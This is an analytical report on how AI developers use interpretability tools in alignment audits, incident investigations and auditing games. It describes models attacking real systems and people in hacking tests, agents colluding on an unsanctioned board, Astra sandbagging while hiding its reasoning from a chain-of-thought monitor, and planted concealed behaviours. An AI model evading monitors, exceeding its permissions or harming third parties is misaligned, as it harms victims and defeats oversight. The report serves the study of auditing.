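| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | About 10 months |
| Activation oracles that answer questions | December 2025 | None in the audits from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | None yet |
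| NLAs | May 7, 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | −91 days |

The two-year figure for SAEs may be slightly too high. If the unspecified pilots on Opus 4 involved an SAE, first use came four months earlier. The figure also includes development time as well as delay in adoption, because researchers had to scale SAEs up from small models before they could use them to audit a commercial model.

The lag between a tool's publication and its use in an audit can depend on what the tool is called. Under the February card's name for it, activation oracles, Anthropic appears to have adopted the tool about two months after Karvonen and colleagues published the method. Under the May paper's name, NLAs, the lag is minus 91 days because the audit came before the paper. An idea similar to NLAs dates from 2023, and counting from then would make the lag more than two years.

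Anthropic can also adopt details of outside research quickly. For the Opus 4.5 audit, it took one set of contrasting prompts from a paper that Hua and others published in October 2025, about a month before the release. The company was already steering against evaluation awareness, so it only had to run new prompts through an existing procedure. This took far less work than training an SAE or an NLA on a new model.

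The three lags, of two years, ten months and minus three months, are too few to establish a trend, and all come from Anthropic, which helped develop the methods. Several people worked on both the NLA paper and the audit, so the method did not have to spread from one group to another. When a developer builds a tool for its own audits and describes it later, the lag mostly measures how long the paper took to write.

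## The published record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use interpretability methods in public products, in the form of classifiers that read a model's activations to catch misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. These classifiers look at what a user wants or what the model is about to write, whereas an alignment audit looks for unwanted goals in the model itself. A developer can publish interpretability research and run such classifiers on live traffic without using any white-box method to assess a particular model's safety, so each of these three activities needs separate evidence.

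### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. A probe should flag a question about how to break into a database, but not one about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Having an equally capable second language model read every prompt might double the cost of running Gemini. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

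The simplest probe in the study scores each of the $n$ tokens in a prompt and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

This probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts full of code. It averages its scores across all the tokens in a prompt, which dilutes the signal from the harmful ones. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

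A probe could instead score a prompt by its highest-scoring token, because padding can't lower that score. But the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is that one of its tokens will score high by accident. One probe of this kind missed only 0.4% of long attacks but wrongly flagged almost 8% of long harmless prompts, and a variant flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

The design that the researchers chose for further tests takes a weighted average over every window of 10 consecutive tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

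$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of a token and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe gives it. With equal weights, the harmful request in the example scores 10 however long the prompt is, while one stray token that scores 10 among harmless ones raises its window's score only to 0.1. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts, and it missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. They also got good results by training another type of probe on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

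To compare the probes with language models, Kramár and colleagues combined all the errors into one rate, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request 10 times as much as a missed attack because they wanted to avoid blocking ordinary users. The chosen probe had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the simple average, 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper sometimes describes its probes as better than the language models, but in its full results Flash and Pro are slightly ahead, with wide margins of error. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

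The two kinds of classifier can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe classifies the cases it scores very high or very low and a language model classifies the rest. When 8% of cases went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error again overlap.

The chosen probe had a low overall error, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

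Google DeepMind used these findings to deploy probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The paper gives no deployment date, so the lag between a method's publication and its use in a product is best measured to January 2026, when the paper appeared. That lag is almost ten years counting from the first linear probes in 2016, and about a year at most counting from the 2025 paper that introduced averaging over windows.

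Probes were easier to evaluate here than they are in an alignment audit. Security experts could label thousands of prompts as attacks or harmless, and the researchers could measure how often each probe was wrong. Nobody has a comparable set of commercial models labelled by whether they have hidden goals. There was also an expensive alternative that did the same job, so the probes' relative advantage was easy to calculate.

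### Google DeepMind's research and safety reports

Google DeepMind also publishes interpretability tools for outside researchers. Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Releasing these tools isn't evidence that Google used the methods to audit Gemini, its commercial model.

In an informal update on its interpretability team's research, Google DeepMind reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team used Gemini's fine-tuning data to train a model that had only been through pretraining. It did not expect this result and planned to use it in future safety work. An experiment like this doesn't require reading activations, so interpretability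 researchers can influence a company's safety work without any white-box method entering an audit.

Evidence that Google DeepMind uses interpretability in audits would most likely appear in the safety reports it publishes for its main models and summarises in their model cards. These reports follow the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, automated machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment.

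This structure may make white-box evidence less likely to appear. The four main headings mostly require the developer to measure what the model can do, and behavioural tests do that directly. White-box methods add more when the question is why a model behaves as it does. That question matters most for misalignment, the part of the framework that is still exploratory.

### OpenAI's research and activation classifiers

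Some of OpenAI's interpretability research is closely related to alignment auditing. Researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced this effect to features that represent a persona, or type of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a single such feature can control the behaviour in both directions. It also cautions that a feature found in an already misaligned model may only describe the problem, and therefore looks for the persona before the harmful training takes place. A persona direction known in advance could give auditors a warning sign during training.

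OpenAI has also published work on SAE latent attribution, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular response. An auditor could use it much like an attribution graph. The persona research used model organisms, so it doesn't count as adoption in routine safety audits.

In July 2026, OpenAI began monitoring model activations in its products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "newly added activation classifiers" for sensitive subjects on Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable public model, explains how the classifiers work. As the model writes, a classifier monitors its activations for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If the classifier finds such signs, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content, then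 either blocks the reply or lets it continue. OpenAI trains new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk cases. For all conversations, it uses activation classifiers together with older text classifiers to decide which messages go to a slower reasoning model. This resembles the Gemini cascade, in which an activation classifier selects cases for a language model that takes more compute to run. Kramár and colleagues studied the cascade only on users' prompts, whereas OpenAI's system also reads replies and can stop one halfway through.

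The word "probe" can be misleading in these reports. OpenAI used "probes" to identify refusals in its biology tests of Astra, but didn't explain in the card whether they read activations or text. Counting every mention of probes as white-box use could therefore overstate a company's use of white-box methods.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring as a substitute

OpenAI's alignment assessment of Astra relied on a black-box method, chain-of-thought monitoring. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Chain-of-thought monitoring gives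 results in ordinary language and doesn't require training an SAE or an NLA. If a model writes down its reasons for misbehaving, a white-box method adds little.

The alignment and monitorability sections of the Astra card contain results from behaviour and chains of thought, but none from white-box methods. In the largest test, OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its chains of thought, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had voiced this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

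This check can't rule out awareness that Astra did not write down. A steering experiment like Anthropic's on Sonnet 4.5 would have tested OpenAI's conclusion more directly. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that the model voiced awareness in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time for testing.

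Astra also made chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable. Before Astra, OpenAI had found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. OpenAI tested whether models could control what their reasoning revealed by giving them problems with instructions about how to reason. When the reasoning ran 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

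Such control could let a model hide deliberate failure. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without letting a monitor notice. The monitor, which saw only the chain of thought, caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated that Astra, when it must answer without written reasoning, can solve about half of maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

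Chain-of-thought monitoring can still be useful despite these results. In most of the tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitor. Astra also failed to hide reasoning that it needed to write down. When it had to solve a long maths problem secretly during a coding task, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. The greatest risk is therefore a deception simple enough to need no written reasoning, such as a deliberately wrong answer. A white-box method could help detect this, because the model computes activations even when it writes nothing, but the method would still have to work on a model that is trying to deceive.

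OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on September 3, stressed the need for "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought" and named activation monitoring as one alternative under investigation. OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. As Gizmodo notes, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's case for white-box auditing became stronger mainly because chain-of-thought monitoring, which is easier to do, became less reliable.

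### How the developers compare

The table uses the stages of adoption in audits and lists product use separately. "Not established" means the evidence does not show whether a method is used.

| Developer | First reported use in an audit | Repeated use | Required use | Activation classifiers in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SAE features, September 2025 | SAE features, from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview | Not established | Not compared |
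| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established | Gemini, reported January 2026 |
| OpenAI | None in Astra's alignment and monitorability sections; earlier models not established | Not established | Not established | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reported July 2026; GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic has by far the clearest record of using white-box methods in alignment audits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the skills and infrastructure to read activations at scale, since they already do so in their products. But they have not clearly shown that they read activations to look for unwanted goals before releasing a model.

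Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers are not in the table, but readers can't infer from this whether they use these methods. For developers that release their models' weights, checking who did the work is especially important. Outside researchers tested NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but that doesn't mean Alibaba uses NLAs in its own audits.

### What silence in a report can show

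A simple formula shows how much a missing mention reveals. Let $u$ be the probability, before reading the report, that a developer used a method, and $d$ the probability that it would mention the method if it had used it. If the report doesn't mention the method, the probability of use becomes

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{u(1-d)}{u(1-d) + (1-u)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer uses a particular interpretability method in its safety audits, then finds that the developer has not reported using it. If the developer would report 90% of the methods it uses, the probability falls to 9%. If it would report only 30%, the probability falls to 41%.

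OpenAI probably has a lower $d$ than Anthropic. The commentator thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain. OpenAI also describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report that omits some details because they might help attackers. But OpenAI did disclose its activation classifiers, which attackers have an obvious reason to study, so secrecy alone is a weak explanation for the lack of white-box results in the card's alignment section. OpenAI says it is still investigating activation monitoring. This suggests, more strongly than silence would, that as of September 2026 it did not rely on activations to monitor for misalignment, although its researchers may have tried it.

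A developer could show that it did not use interpretability methods in an assessment by publishing a complete list of the methods it did use, or by stating what it left out, as Anthropic partly did for Opus 4. An outside auditor could also interview staff and check internal procedures and computing records. White-box work on a large model usually leaves traces, such as saved activations or trained SAEs, but the auditor would have to trust that the records were complete. It is easier to show that a developer did use these methods, because one published result is enough with the model, method and date specified.

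## Investigations after incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems and people during tests of their hacking skills, and developers and outside investigators tried to find out why. Such an investigation starts from a known action and a saved transcript, unlike a release audit. Anthropic applied white-box methods to its own incidents and published the numbers, but those numbers were weaker evidence than simple experiments with edited transcripts.

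### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real targets. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

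When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, it wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that Claude repeatedly wrote this in its chain of thought. At least one outside reader asked whether Anthropic had applied NLAs or activation oracles. Six weeks later, Anthropic published a longer assessment that included NLAs, and withdrew the claim as too strong.

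The assessment examined whether Mythos 5 had sincerely believed it was in a simulation or had doubts it didn't write down. A model that suspects the truth and carries on is more worrying than one that is honestly mistaken, because the mistaken model may behave well once it has better information.

Anthropic looked for doubts with NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of texts. A strong match for "perhaps" suggests the model's state resembles one that precedes that word. Researchers also used NLAs to look for rationalisation, where the model constructs reasons to justify continuing. To do this, they paused the transcripts, asked the models follow-up questions and examined the activations behind the answers.

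| White-box signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words of uncertainty while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA: "this is real" while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA: rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
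| NLA: rationalisation when an internal research model said it would not attack real targets, then continued | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal where the model chose to stop |

The 19% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA text described a real one. "Real" could mean that the page was on the live internet, or only that it had loaded and looked authentic. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text raised the question of realism. Running the same NLAs on transcripts from hacking tests that really were simulated would provide a comparison. If "this is real" appeared in 19% of those actions too, the signal would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

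The rationalisation results have a similar problem. Anthropic counted an answer if at least three of five NLA samples each contained 10 or more tokens with the signal. This rule filters out rare mistakes, but if each sample independently had a 20% chance of showing the signal by mistake, about 6% of answers would still pass. Anthropic also gives a harmless explanation: the NLA may only be describing the text, since an answer that argues for continuing is literally a justification for continuing.

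The research model's results do have a comparison group, but Anthropic doesn't give its size. If the group was the 15 answers to the same question in which the model stopped, it would show no hits about half the time even if the true rate were 5%. For most of that model's original transcript, the white-box methods found no sign that it believed the internet was real without writing so. Anthropic calls its white-box evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" when combined with the other evidence.

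### Corroboration from edited transcripts

The other evidence was much clearer. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently read the evidence correctly, but something in the accumulated context led it to a convenient conclusion. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not see its answer (27% of cases, compared with 13%).

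Researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the network was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, roughly the same share as before. It abandoned its original route only when told explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, but in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

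The reruns are the strongest evidence that the model's stated belief did not drive its behaviour, because they measure what it did and require no reading of its internal state. However, every rerun began from a transcript in which the model was already pursuing the attack. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model may therefore have seemed indifferent partly because it tended to continue what it had already started.

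Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic reported no white-box results for this model. The model had written that the company was real, so Anthropic needed to find out whether it thought it had permission, and reruns answered that question. The model acted against the company in 69% of them. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

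Anthropic did not determine whether Mythos 5 was sincere. It found no evidence that the model explicitly knew its reasoning was dishonest, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience with them, although the mistaken claim in July came from taking written reasoning at face value.

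The investigation did not find a single root cause, and the closest it came was a result from a training experiment. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. A version trained on more tasks of this kind had a median score of 2 out of 10 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

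### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate incident in July raised the same question about Mythos 5's treatment of people. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of them, a model acted against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August UK AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

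The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The institute also edited the model's summary of its earlier actions to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

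Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Both sets of results are behavioural. It is unclear whether Anthropic used interpretability on this incident, so only Anthropic's September assessment clearly counts as a white-box investigation.

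The institute had the model's raw chain of thought. This is more than outsiders may normally see, because Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, as The Record notes. The institute still concluded that written reasoning alone cannot show exactly what drove the model, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about its training.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Researchers could gather white-box evidence on this question by steering the newer models to suppress that awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and checking whether attacks increase.

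The experiment would need more care here, because awareness of being tested could have two opposite effects. A model may attack more freely if it represents the people in the scenario as not real, but hold back if it represents its conduct as being checked. Steering with a single vector for "this is a test" could weaken both representations and show no net change, so researchers would have to find a separate direction for each.

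### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

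The investigators relied on transcripts and written reasoning. In a post archived by The Code, one of them says the team asked whether the agents knew that their actions were undesired, how the agents reasoned about helping one another, and how they engaged in deception. The investigator thought the team understood these points fairly well overall, but expected such work to become harder. The team inferred that the agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

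White-box methods have less to add when hundreds of agents write down their reasons. They would have been most useful for agents that joined in without explaining themselves, whose activations might have shown whether they recognised the attack as unwanted. But noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Researchers usually recompute activations by running the model on saved text, so an NLA applied to a faked transcript would describe events that never happened. Saving activations during the original run would avoid this, but would require a lot of storage.

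It is unclear whether the outside team could examine activations. Six days would also have been very little time to train an NLA on a new model and check its output. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, but does not mention access to activations. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read it or test another model on it, but repeating the white-box analysis requires Mythos 5's weights.

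### Incidents as a source of demand

An incident gives researchers good reasons to try a white-box method. They have a specific question to answer and a fixed transcript on which to compare several methods. They also have more time. Anthropic's assessment came 41 days after its first disclosure, and the October reports came 80 days after the institute's. By contrast, Mythos Preview had a 24-hour window of alignment testing before staff could use it. The public also wants to know the cause of an incident. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that incident investigations examine whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full answer could take months.

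Incidents were nevertheless not the reason Anthropic first adopted these methods, because it had reported SAE features in an audit in September 2025 and NLA results in February 2026, almost six months before the July disclosure. It is more likely that the methods it already had shaped its investigations. Anthropic could publish NLA results within six weeks because it already had working NLAs. The T-lens may be an exception, since it was not among the main white-box methods in the audits up to Mythos Preview.

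Incidents could still make interpretability methods a routine part of audits, but so far the clearest changes have been to black-box tests. After its investigation, Anthropic made three simulated scenarios a standard part of pre-release alignment testing, which is closer to required use than anything established for its white-box methods. It also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as unreal. Removing that reasoning from the monitor's input, which is much easier than reading activations, raised the share of the model's actions it flagged from about 1% to about 50%.

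Anthropic's pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody had tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. White-box methods can only examine transcripts that someone has generated, so they could not make up for the missing scenario.

This evidence comes from very few cases, and white-box figures exist for only two models, both from one developer. Anthropic chose the cases because the outcome was harmful. Its researchers already knew that the internet was real when they searched the NLA texts for signs that the model knew it too. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to grade the results.

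## Controlled tests: do the tools help an auditor?

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with the model, so it is hard to tell how much a tool contributed. Model organisms avoid this problem because researchers already know the flaw. Anthropic took part in four experiments with model organisms between March 2025 and May 2026, and white-box methods helped some of the auditors in each. But in the largest experiment, the most successful tools were prompting methods that don't require access to the model's activations.

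### One hidden goal, four human teams

The first experiment used the Claude 3.5 Haiku model that puts chocolate in omelettes to score well with reward models. One group at Anthropic trained the model and kept the details secret from four teams of researchers. The teams began with an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then gave them one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

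Three of the four teams answered correctly, and all three had access to a sample of the model's training data, which the fourth team lacked. The key step was finding the few documents that described reward models' errors. A team could then read the full list in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

The teams tried several methods, such as asking the model to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. When they began the reply as a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

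The best team found the training documents with 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active SAE features, and found one for reward model biases. Anthropic's researchers found the documents just as easily by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. This weakened the initial impression that the team had found a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding.

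The SAE had a clearer advantage with the omelette recipe. A semantic search for similar texts finds only more recipes, while the SAE revealed the reward-model bias. The researchers also switched the features for this bias on and off, which confirmed that these features helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Four teams are too few to show how much the training data mattered. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to the data, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and wrote that its work did not yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

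### AI auditors and the role of training data

Human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can compare many runs with and without a tool. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the Haiku model's hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Because the agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

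Extra attempts alone could produce a gain of this size, because four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, include at least one success about 43% of the time. The combining step still had to pick out the right finding, and it did so without being given the answer. Both figures may be too high for other targets, because Anthropic also used the Haiku model while developing the agent.

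Anthropic tested two other agents on different tasks. One wrote behavioural tests, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to uncovering the hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the Haiku model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about reward models. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as a complicated search engine for those documents. This is a serious limitation when the auditor doesn't have the training data or when no small set of documents explains the flaw.

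Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs could work without this data. They trained an NLA and an SAE for the Haiku model on general text that didn't include the documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the 2025 auditing game. They then ran the auditor with different combinations of conversation, the SAE, the NLA and a search of the training data.

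Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12 to 15% of runs. Agents without one found it in less than 3%, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and applied the NLA to the reply. The NLA's explanations described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

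NLAs mainly helped agents explain odd behaviours they had already noticed. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

NLAs raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. But agents did better still when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents. With all the data, they mostly searched in the wrong place because they tended to assume that the flaw came from later stages of training. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. An NLA gave no benefit there, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction.

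Two choices probably helped the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internal state, because they found the 2025 scheme undervalued such evidence. The new scheme may well be fairer, but it favours agents with white-box tools.

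The NLA began as a copy of the Haiku model, so it had some knowledge of the documents even though its training data did not include them. This advantage is legitimate because a developer auditing a commercial model would start the same way. Errors in NLA texts are a greater concern. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their claims about general topics are accurate about 64% of the time, and their specific quotes or numbers only 24%.

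### AuditBench

A tool that works on one model may not work on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 different behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests.

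The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 40,000 invented documents describing it and others on 3,000 transcripts of conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked, the document-trained models initially confessed on about 51% of prompts and the transcript-trained models on 9%. The researchers then trained the models to conceal the behaviour, using either a weaker method that shows them only good replies or a stronger one that also penalises confessions. Combining the two teaching methods with the two concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

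The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted 10 guesses. Another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The auditor investigated each audited model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Every set included ordinary conversation. Three black-box tools changed how the model produced text: prefilling, user sampling (the model writes the user's message) and text completion (the model continues raw text outside a chat). The researchers also made a scaffolded version of each, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and gives the auditor the results. Another black-box tool provided transcripts from Petri, an open-source auditing agent.

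The five white-box tools were SAE features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into predictions of the next token. One kind of steering pushed the model towards honesty, and the other towards the state that prefilling produces.

| Tools, in addition to conversation | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
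| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Auditors could find behaviours that show up in most replies, such as flattery, through conversation alone. How much white-box tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| Target | Average success with white-box tools, compared with conversation alone |
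|---|---|
| Document-trained, weaker concealment | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Transcript-trained, weaker concealment | Roughly the same, about 34% |
| Document-trained, stronger concealment | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Transcript-trained, stronger concealment | 3.8 percentage points lower |

These averages understate the benefit of some of the tools because they include honesty steering, which reduced success by 13 points across all the models. The other four white-box tools had an average gain of about 3 points. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little. On transcript-trained models with stronger concealment, though, no tool of any kind beat conversation by more than 2.1 points.

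White-box tools did make a large difference to some individual behaviours. One document-trained model with weaker concealment was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. (The first version of the results, from March 2026, gave 0% for conversation and 88% for the oracle.) SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about policy. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion did slightly better, with 15 of 16 each.

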